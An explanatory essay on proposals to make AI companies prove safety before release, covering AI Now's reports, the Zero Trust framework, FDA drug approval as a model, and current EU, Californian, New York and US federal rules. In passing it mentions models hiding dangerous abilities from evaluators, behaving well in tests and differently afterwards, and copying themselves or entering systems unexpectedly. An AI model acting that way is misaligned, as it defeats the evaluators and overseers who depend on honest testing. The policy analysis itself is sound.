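# Should AI companies have to show that their systems are safe before release?

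## What did AI Now propose, and why?

Shifting the burden of proof in artificial intelligence (AI) regulation means requiring companies to supply evidence that their systems are safe, so that regulators and the public no longer have to show that the systems are harmful. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, proposed an early version of this. The institute started in 2017, became independent in mid-2022 and accepts no funding from corporate donors. Starting in 2021, several of its members advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and ChatGPT came out during their last month there.

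The report that followed in April 2023, *Confronting tech power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), is mainly about economic and political power. It argues that a handful of large companies control the data and computing power on which AI depends, and it sets four priorities for countering that control. The first is to put the burden of proof on companies. The others are to join up separate areas of policy such as privacy and competition, to notice when industry makes a reform ineffective, and to use means other than legislation, including worker organising and shareholder pressure. The proposal therefore began as a remedy for an imbalance of power, which explains why it covers mergers and workplaces, as a product safety scheme normally would not.

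### Burden, standard and timing

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence on a disputed question, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be to meet the burden. In court, a prosecutor and a person suing over a broken contract both carry the burden, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

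In an invented example, a hundred AI systems are ready for release. The evidence shows that 60 are safe and 5 are harmful, but is unclear about the other 35. If a regulator has to prove harm to stop a release, it can stop only 5, and 95 systems reach the public. If companies have to prove safety, 60 do. The burden of proof affects only the 35 unclear systems. If 7 of those would do damage, requiring proof of harm lets all 7 onto the market, while requiring proof of safety keeps them off it, along with 28 harmless systems. The standard of proof also matters, because a stricter safety test might pass only 40 of the 60.

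Companies can bear the burden of proof before or after release. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must satisfy before it releases a product, while ex post regulation relies on investigations, penalties and lawsuits after harm has occurred. The burden on companies often comes with ex ante rules, but US employment law can also impose it in a dispute after the fact. Once workers show that a hiring test screens out a protected group at a markedly higher rate, the employer has to justify the test as related to the job.

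### The first priority

In its report, the AI Now Institute asks that companies "demonstrate that they are not doing harm". Currently, it says, the public and regulators have to find harms, investigate them and work out remedies after the damage is done.

Much of that work falls to journalists and independent researchers. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined the risk scores that US courts used in criminal cases, and in 2018 the Gender Shades project at the MIT Media Lab tested commercial software that classifies faces. Kak and Myers West give such investigations a good deal of credit but argue that a society should not depend on them. An investigation can start only once a system is in use, and it often starts much later because people may not know that an AI system has judged them. The investigators are also outsiders, and the systems' owners hold the data and can withdraw access to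 it. The AI Now Institute notes that in August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising and misinformation on Facebook.

AI Now's alternative borrows from finance, where, after repeated crises, firms must show that they are limiting harm. AI Now also mentions food and medicine in passing. It is less clear exactly what an AI company would have to show, because the report contains at least four different demands.

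The most modest standard is compliance with existing law. Kak and Myers West favour a "due-diligence approach" in which firms show that they have obeyed the rules, so that regulators or civil society no longer have to prove violations. The test already exists in statutes on discrimination, consumer protection and other matters. The weakness is that a lawful system can still do damage that no statute covers.

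AI Now makes a much stronger demand later, in its recommendations about audits. It calls for rules requiring companies to demonstrate that systems are "fit for public and/or commercial release". This passage comes closest to the popular summary of AI Now's position, that companies should prove safety before they sell. But AI Now does not define fitness or name the body that would judge it. The headline priority's wording, that companies "are not doing harm", would apply just as well to a product already on the market.

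The other two demands concern relationships of power. In workplace surveillance, the AI Now Institute wants to move the burden of proof from workers to the employers who use monitoring software and the developers who sell it. Its chapter on the subject argues that disclosure is not enough, because telling workers that an employer has used an algorithm to push down their wages is no substitute for rules that make wages fair. In competition policy, the burden would fall on merging firms. AI Now supports the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, a 2021 bill that would require a dominant platform to show that an acquisition is not anticompetitive, partly because the agencies that review mergers are short of staff and money. The evidence in a merger review concerns a market and has little to do with whether any AI system works safely.

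These demands all put the burden of justification on companies, but a reader can accept one without the rest. For example, someone could agree that an employer should have to justify its monitoring software without agreeing that a developer should wait for permission to release a chatbot. None of the demands includes a standard of proof.

### Why some uses get a ban

Under a burden-of-proof rule, a company with good enough evidence can release its system. Kak and Myers West want some uses of AI barred whatever the evidence, so they propose bright-line rules for those uses, meaning prohibitions or limits that apply without case-by-case weighing.

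AI Now's main example is emotion recognition, software that claims to infer what people feel from signals such as facial expression. AI Now objects that the software rests on pseudoscience and discriminates. A burden rule could address that objection, because a vendor whose product does not work would fail the test. AI Now also holds that employers have no business trying to read their employees' inner states for profit. This second objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly, and would probably be stronger, since accurate software would intrude further. Testing cannot answer it, so AI Now calls for a ban.

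AI Now also favours bans because it thinks they are easier to enforce, as they leave a company less to argue about. It points to cities that have already banned facial recognition, and contrasts them with Washington state, where Microsoft supported a law that prescribed audits and consultation while many campaigners wanted to stop police use altogether. Bans can still be disputed, though. AI Now concedes that a rule against monitoring people outside work needs a definition of where work ends, which remote working has made difficult.

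### The case against relying on audits

By 2023 many legislators and companies had settled on a different answer to harmful AI, which was to audit it. An audit is an examination of an AI system. The AI Now Institute calls it first-party when the system's maker does it, second-party when a paid contractor does, and third-party when the auditor is an independent outsider with no contract with the company. Consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte sell second-party audits. Gender Shades and the ProPublica investigation are third-party audits.

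The institute's most serious criticism is that nobody has settled what auditors should look for. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that came into force in 2022, requires large platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights". That phrase is so broad that the auditor or the company can limit the audit to the least threatening questions. Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods in the absence of official ones. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because the harms were too diffuse for any template. Regulators' inspections look better by comparison because they can examine whether a company broke a defined rule, as Australia's competition authority did when it examined the algorithms of the travel site Trivago. Inspectors in such cases can also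 compare the technical findings with other evidence, such as executives' testimony.

AI Now also argues that audits tend to measure the wrong thing. Testers usually check a system's technical performance in laboratory-like conditions, which reveals little about how an employer or a police force will use it. Some proposals try to fix this by involving affected communities or giving vetted researchers access to company data, but they leave the work to the people with the least time and money for it. The company also still controls access, because it can dispute who counts as a researcher or invoke trade secrecy before publication.

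Kak and Myers West object to making audits the primary policy, but not to auditing itself. They say that in an ideal world, audits would exist alongside clear standards and prohibitions.

### Does a company's own proof do better?

If a company must show that its system is harmless, the evidence will come from its own staff or from contractors it pays. This is in effect a first-party or second-party audit, so the institute's criticisms of such audits may also apply to its own proposal.

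The AI Now Institute itself describes how HireVue, a company that sells AI hiring software, commissioned an audit to show that its product was unbiased, then released the results selectively and misdescribed what the audit had covered. The audit had left out the facial analysis and the predictions of job performance that critics had attacked. A rule that merely required HireVue to produce evidence would have rewarded this. Developers have much the same conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as a remedy, because insurers would have their own money at stake when they assess the risk.

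The lack of a standard for harm is just as much of a problem. Without one, a company can pick an easy definition and meet it, or a hostile regulator can reject whatever the company submits.

Moving the burden of proof to the company does fix the unequal division of labour, because the company pays for the tests and already has the data, engineers and access to run them. It also gives the company a reason to disclose information, since an unclear case now counts against it, whereas it would count in its favour if outsiders had to prove harm. This is an advantage over voluntary audits, but it depends on someone other than the company setting the test in advance and having the power to refuse release. The April report gives little detail on who that would be.

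### The Zero Trust framework

Four months later, on 10 August 2023, AI Now and two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published a fuller plan for US policymakers. Accountable Tech (2023) timed the announcement for the eve of DEF CON, a hacker convention where AI companies had agreed to let the public attack their models, and presented the plan as an antidote to self-regulation.

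Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) has three principles: enforce existing laws immediately, prefer bright-line rules, and make companies prove at each phase of a system's life that it is not harmful. The bright-line rules would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, remote biometric identification such as facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. Companies would have to prove that any system not banned is not harmful. This requirement has changed slightly since April, when companies had to prove that they themselves do no harm, and is now closer to a product test.

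Before release, a company would have to:

- document how it looks for reasonably foreseeable harms and how it proposes to reduce them;
- demonstrate compliance with the law throughout development, as far as its place in the supply chain allows;
- show that the system works as intended and as advertised;
- meet the five protections in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which concern safety and effectiveness, discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative;
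- carry out any further tests, disclosures or changes that regulators require before approval, after which a public version of the documentation would go into a federal database.

After release, it would have to:

- monitor risks continuously, with yearly assessments of the effects on civil rights and privacy, and publish them;
- give independent third-party auditors full access to the system's data and programming interface;
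- run a simple complaints procedure and report serious risks quickly;
- tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, what it is for, how it works in outline and how to opt out or reach a human;
- in the case of generative AI, follow standards for marking where content came from, and observe bans on uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent and deceiving voters.

The word "approval" implies premarket approval, a regime in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed its evidence and agreed. The groups use drug regulation as a guide but say they are not necessarily asking for an equivalent agency. They still include audits, but in a supporting role and on terms meant to prevent a repeat of HireVue.

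The groups accept that no single test will fit every system. They compare a tool for detecting early signs of disease, an automated screen for job applicants and a large language model. The first two are applications, meaning products built for a particular use, so a tester can describe what failure would look like, such as a missed tumour or a qualified applicant turned away because of race. The language model is a general-purpose model, which people can use in many ways, not all of them known at release. The framework lists duties for general-purpose models but doesn't define how to measure success.

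The three groups were mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and misleading claims, but extending the rule to every phase has since found support on other grounds. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, argues that a powerful model can do damage while it is still inside the company, through misuse, misaligned behaviour or theft. If this is right, a check at the moment of release comes too late for some risks.

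In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, quoted the framework and agreed that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems work as claimed. But NTIA thought it impractical to certify every system before release, and worried that compulsory licensing would protect established firms from new ones.

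### A similar rule from a different worry

Two weeks after AI Now's report, Akash (2023), writing on an online forum, proposed nearly the same rule in *Reframing the burden of proof*, but to address a different danger, that AI might permanently disempower or destroy humanity. Kak and Myers West had complained that energy was going to "far-off hypotheticals", and they probably meant dangers like this one.

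The post is about model evaluations, tests that look for dangerous abilities in a model. Akash wrote that some people working on them assumed a company could release a model so long as ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, found nothing wrong with it. Under that assumption, the 35 unclear systems out of the hundred would be released. Akash objected that the possible losses are far larger than the gain from having safe AI a few years or decades sooner, and that evaluators may never learn to detect every danger, particularly in a model with an incentive to hide it. In an argument similar to AI Now's, the post adds that developers will have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor. Akash concluded that developers should supply the evidence and that a government or government-approved body should review it. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a later paper on the risks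 of advanced AI, adds that the burden already lies with the developer or manufacturer in high-risk industries with mature risk management.

Akash and AI Now are most alike on who should do the work of showing that a system is safe. Akash went further on the standard of proof, mentioning research into what evidence would support a claim of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" and admitting that nobody yet had concrete answers. Under a standard that high, far fewer than the 60 systems that passed in the invented example would pass, and possibly none of the most capable models. Akash accepted this consequence, arguing that developers should have to devise tests that can prove their models safe, and that society should err on the side of caution until they do.

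## How does drug approval work, and how much of it fits AI?

Drug regulation, which the Zero Trust framework uses as a guide, is the best-known case of companies having the burden of proof before they can sell a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they have met it.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a promising compound first studies its dose and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. Before testing it on people, the company needs the FDA to accept it as an "investigational new drug". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the three phases of human trials that follow. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease. Phases II and III test safety and efficacy (whether the drug works) in people who do.

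FDA staff and the company agree on an endpoint for each trial, the measurable outcome that will decide whether the drug worked. For a cancer drug, this might be how many patients are alive after five years. To avoid the long wait, the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that usually goes along with the outcome people care about, such as a shrinking tumour. In some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs this way. But a drug may shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer.

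The company then submits its results, and FDA reviewers typically take 6 to 10 months to decide. They weigh safety and efficacy together, so side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug that prolongs the lives of dying patients. They also review the label, which sets out the approved use and the warnings. According to the Zero Trust framework, about one in ten drugs that enter trials win approval. Companies abandon many of the others after a poor trial, before the FDA makes a decision.

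Once a drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of harm from doctors, insurers and manufacturers, and searches health records for signs of harm that nobody has reported. It can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. This part of the system works less well. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

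### How drug makers came to carry the burden

For much of its history, US drug law worked roughly as AI regulation does now. A 1906 act set rules for labels and let the government remove bad products after they went on sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

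Congress responded with the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. But according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, the FDA had only 60 days to refuse an application. Delays or understaffing at the agency therefore still favoured the company.

The next change came after thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad because the FDA had declined to approve it. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days to review each application and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

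### What AI Now learned from the FDA

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (August 2024) came from a project that began in early 2023, when several governments and AI companies were discussing checks before release. AI Now brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists, journalists and academics to consider whether AI needs an FDA, and published ten interim conclusions before the longer study. The study synthesizes expert opinion on how drug regulation works, so it cannot show that approval would make AI safer. AI Now takes no position on whether to create a new agency and calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor.

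AI Now traces the FDA's power to its control of market entry. A rich technology company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a drug company cannot sell a drug without approval. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. Doctors and insurers provide a further check because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved. The United States has no comparable approval requirement for AI, and no comparable regulator. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which does much of the enforcement on AI, had $430 million in 2023.

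A second lesson is that requiring approval can produce knowledge about a product. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies have so far preferred red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The companies choose these tests themselves, and the tests look for weaknesses without establishing whether the product does its job. A company that needs approval has to convince a regulator with a stricter standard than its own, so it runs more tests than it otherwise would.

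AI Now thinks that requiring documentation would be a big improvement even without requiring approval. This is probably right, since investigators would at least have records to examine. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's ability to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to reject drugs. A regulator that can demand documents but can't reject a product may therefore get worse documents.

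AI Now's most distinctive point is that a regulator cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of a product's benefits, or efficacy. Debates on AI policy mostly concern harm and tend to take the benefits for granted. AI Now expects that some kinds of AI would fail an efficacy test, noting how often researchers have failed to reproduce published results in machine learning. It also wants efficacy to include benefits to society, since a product can make money for its owner and do little for anyone else.

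AI Now's main reservation in the study is that all this works best for applications. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" for general-purpose models, because nobody can list their possible harms in advance.

### A hiring tool and a chatbot

A hypothetical hiring tool shows how much of the drug approval method can apply to AI. Its intended use is to rank applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. A reasonable endpoint would be the share of recommended applicants who are doing the job well a year later, and how often the tool rejects qualified people from each racial group and sex.

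The trial would be possible but awkward, because the employer would have to hire some people the tool had ranked low to find out how well they do the job. The vendor might prefer a surrogate endpoint, such as scores in a structured interview. That would be faster, but interview scores, like tumour size, can be a poor guide to the outcome that matters. If interviewers favour confident talkers, for example, a tool that predicts interview scores will favour them too, whether or not they do the job well.

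The people at risk from the hiring tool are the applicants, who did not choose it and may not know about it. The AI Now Institute emphasizes this difference between the users of AI, who buy it, and the people they use it on. A patient who takes a drug bears the risk and gets the benefit. With the hiring tool, the employer saves time while the applicant may miss out on a job, so the regulator has to decide whose benefit counts as efficacy.

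When the vendor updates the tool, the regulator can ask the vendor to repeat all or part of the trial, since the endpoint still applies. This is harder if the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, which might change without the vendor knowing exactly how. AI Now therefore wants, at a minimum, clear documentation of such models, including their training data.

A general-purpose chatbot is hard to fit into this process from the first step, because it has no single intended use. People may ask the same system to explain a blood test, write software or draft a fraudulent email. A regulator could set an endpoint for each use it thought of, such as accuracy on medical questions, but good results on those would reveal little about fraud. The regulator would also have to decide how much help with blood tests makes up for how much help with fraud.

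The company could list only the tested uses on a label, but users would still type whatever they liked. Doctors also prescribe drugs for purposes not on the label, but they have professional training and patients can sue them. People use chatbots without going through anyone in a similar position. The harm may also fall on someone who has never used the chatbot, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email written with it. An update could change the system's behaviour in every use at once, including untested ones.

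A chatbot company could still prove quite a lot, for example that its model refuses certain requests or answers accurately in a particular field. But these claims cover only parts of the system's behaviour and don't add up to the overall judgement that the FDA makes about a drug.

### Why AI Now keeps returning to finance

AI Now's 2023 report focused on the power of a few large companies. Finance was a natural comparison because financial regulators supervise whole companies, while the FDA mostly judges individual products.

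The 2024 study returns to finance, this time because bank regulators worry about systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one place will spread through the whole system. General-purpose models could create a similar danger. If a thousand hiring, insurance and medical products all use one model, a fault in that model may appear in all of them, and a separate trial of each product could miss the common cause.

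Financial regulators deal with this partly through stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a given shock, such as a deep recession. This method suits general-purpose models better than a clinical trial does, because it requires a list of bad scenarios rather than a single intended use. Regulators also monitor banks continuously. Carpenter and Ezell report that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

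But a stress test provides weaker evidence than a trial because it covers only the scenarios that someone has imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell see the same limitation in AI red-teaming. Financial regulation is therefore a good guide to supervising AI companies, but it does not give them a way to prove that a model is safe.

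### From algorithms to frontier models

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than ChatGPT. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs and suggested learning from the FDA's history before AI caused its own disasters. In 2019, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell proposed drug-style trials for algorithms, with stricter review for some than others, as the FDA regulates medicines more strictly than food supplements.

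In 2023 attention moved to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and test whether models could, for example, copy themselves. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for an FDA-like regime at the same hearing. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that licensing would cause technological stagnation. By July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought compulsory checks before release were a distant prospect in the United States, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, raised the idea again in October 2026.

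The change of target matters because the proposals now concentrate on the kind of AI for which the FDA's method is least suited.

### Can a regulator approve a frontier model?

Carpenter and Ezell give the most careful account of the mismatch between drug approval and AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and ask what it needs to work. With drugs, regulators can usually say what the product is, who makes it, which tests have been done and what might go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for instance, so reviewers know how to look for it and estimate its likelihood.

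Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when those changes make it a new product. They also make evidence harder to pool, because a report of harm from one version may not apply to another. A failed drug does little damage if it is never released, but thieves can copy an unreleased model and use it.

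Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of well-established measures of catastrophic risk is perhaps the biggest obstacle to approving AI the way drugs are approved. Drug trials produce large samples of data on known kinds of harm. AI testers may be unable to estimate the probability of a disaster, or even to imagine it, and a model may have learned to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. The other major obstacle is enforcement, since developers can hide work or move it to countries with looser rules.

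*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, and sets out how an approval process could run. It borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft designs, and gives a hypothetical federal AI agency control over each stage:

1. The company reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that no model had reached at the time, go further.
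2. The company applies for permission to train the model. It describes the design and data, predicts the model's abilities at several points during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are good enough.
3. During training, the agency lists the requirements for release and the company plans experiments to meet each one.
4. After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency checks them. If the model passes, the agency sets the conditions under which the company may release it.
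5. The company keeps monitoring the model, and the agency can order a recall.

This design answers some of Carpenter and Ezell's concerns. Requiring permission before training addresses theft, and the agency can identify the models it covers simply by the computing power used to train them. Training on that scale is also expensive enough to be hard to hide. However, the threshold may not last, because developers could eventually train a dangerous model with less computing power. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, was outperforming the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

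The comparison with aircraft is weakest at the third stage. Engineers know what loads a wing must bear, so the aviation regulator can set a requirement and a test for it. *Certified Safe* admits that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. It calls for urgent work on both before approval begins. The two papers are closer than their tones suggest, because Carpenter and Ezell also say that better tests could make approval workable.

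Drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI could produce similar learning. But they concede that this gradual approach has a serious flaw. The US learned from the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters because it could recover from them, and recovery from the worst AI disasters might be impossible.

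### How the FDA treats generative AI

The FDA already regulates AI products that count as medical devices, under rules that vary with the device's risk. Carpenter (2024) explains in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the joint paper, that full premarket approval is for Class III, the most innovative and risky devices. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is hard to fit into this system for much the same reasons as the chatbot.

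On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. A program that gives patients general information would presumably need less evidence than one that can order treatment. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful products.

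The FDA is also considering whether some devices should have to show that they can competently perform their intended clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). This would be more like examining a doctor than running a drug trial. It could help with a system that gives varied answers, if its maker has specified the tasks.

The FDA proposes to borrow another idea from drug regulation for the general-purpose models inside these devices. A gel capsule maker can give the FDA confidential details of its ingredients, which reviewers use when they assess a drug that comes in that capsule. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) explains that AI developers could submit information about their models in the same way. AI Now had pointed to these drug files as a possible example two years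 earlier, but the FDA's scheme would be voluntary, while AI Now wants documentation to be compulsory.

None of this is binding yet. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency still planned to develop its policy.

Meanwhile, the FDA is letting some products reach patients before it authorises them. On 22 July the FDA (2026) named the first manufacturer in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). According to *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news report citing the US health news site STAT, the pilot allows some generative AI devices onto the market before formal authorisation and has accepted products from Cadence and Limbic. The FDA hopes to learn from their use in real conditions. The pilot should also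 increase the choice of products in a Medicare scheme that pays for technology to help people manage chronic diseases, so some of those patients may be using a device before its maker has proved in the usual way that it is safe and effective.

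## Do companies have to show safety before release today?

The law partly requires companies to show safety before release. The largest AI developers now have to document how they test their models for severe dangers and publish or file the results. No European or American law required this when AI Now wrote its report in April 2023. But neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

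The important difference between disclosure, review and permission is what happens to a company's evidence. Under disclosure, the company publishes its evidence or files it with an agency, and can release the system whatever anyone thinks of it. Under review, someone outside the company examines the evidence and gives an opinion, but the company can still go ahead. Under permission, the company can't release the system until the reviewer agrees. In the invented example, disclosure would let all 35 unclear systems onto the market with documents attached, review would add some unfavourable opinions, and only permission would keep the systems off the market.

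### High-risk applications in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to what AI Now wanted. It bans some uses, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The maker of an application that the Act classes as high-risk must show before sale that it meets a set of requirements. An application can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a lift, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, credit and policing.

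The maker of the warehouse hiring tool described earlier would have to assess the tool's risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and security. It would then carry out a conformity assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils these requirements.

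The maker does this assessment itself for a hiring tool and for most other uses on the list. In AI Now's terms, this is a first-party audit. The maker then signs a declaration, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it. The maker also has much influence over the standard, because the Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and lets the maker decide whether it is.

Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. These include biometric systems whose makers have not fully followed official technical standards, and products such as many medical devices, whose own safety laws already require outside assessment. Their makers need permission before release, though often from a private firm that they pay. For all other systems, national authorities can act only after release, by ordering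 a withdrawal or recall and imposing fines.

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with an amendment of 8 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. Until December 2027, a vendor can sell a hiring tool in Europe without a conformity assessment.

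The main reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how companies should manage quality. A maker that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied, so without the standards companies have to work out for themselves what counts as enough to comply. AI Now had made the same complaint about audits.

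The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time also holds for people who think it demands too little. The duties mostly remain. For example, the law firm Steptoe notes that makers will still have to monitor high-risk systems after sale, although the Commission will now issue guidance on monitoring plans instead of a binding template.

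The July amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Testers can count how often the safeguards fail, which gives a general-purpose image generator something close to a drug trial's endpoint. The provider still doesn't need anyone's approval before release.

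### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by red-teaming, and must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

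These duties are broad, and the Commission has not yet asked for official standards to make them more precise. European Parliament Research says the Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that official standards would. Companies that follow the safety part of the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The companies decide how much risk is acceptable, within the code's guidelines.

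The AI Office can question the report, demand more information or test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This goes further than disclosure because a public body receives the evidence and can act on it. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer before release, so a model whose safety is unclear reaches the market unless the Commission objects.

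### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same computing threshold that *Certified Safe* proposed for federal approval. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

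SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids it to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not set a level of safety that a model has to reach. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use the law to block a release because a model seems too dangerous.

A company can therefore make compliance easier by writing a less demanding framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of doing roughly this. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has a main safety policy but also wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the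 flexibility.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This partly addresses METR's objection that a check at release comes too late. The AI Act, by contrast, generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to a test of safety. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would still have judged its own model first, but the state could have sued if that judgment was wrong. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law much closer to SB 53, so it now mainly requires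 disclosure. When the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

### Federal policy in the United States

In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering whether the government should vet new AI models before their release. If officials could have refused a model, this would have been the first general requirement in the United States to get permission before releasing AI. In September the administration and leading AI companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as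 nonbinding. By December the vetting idea had not become a permission requirement.

The companies set their first deadlines on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do the following:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety;
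- by the same date, announce a process for internal controls, partly to ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls in place;
- also by 31 January, "aim to have" an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord.

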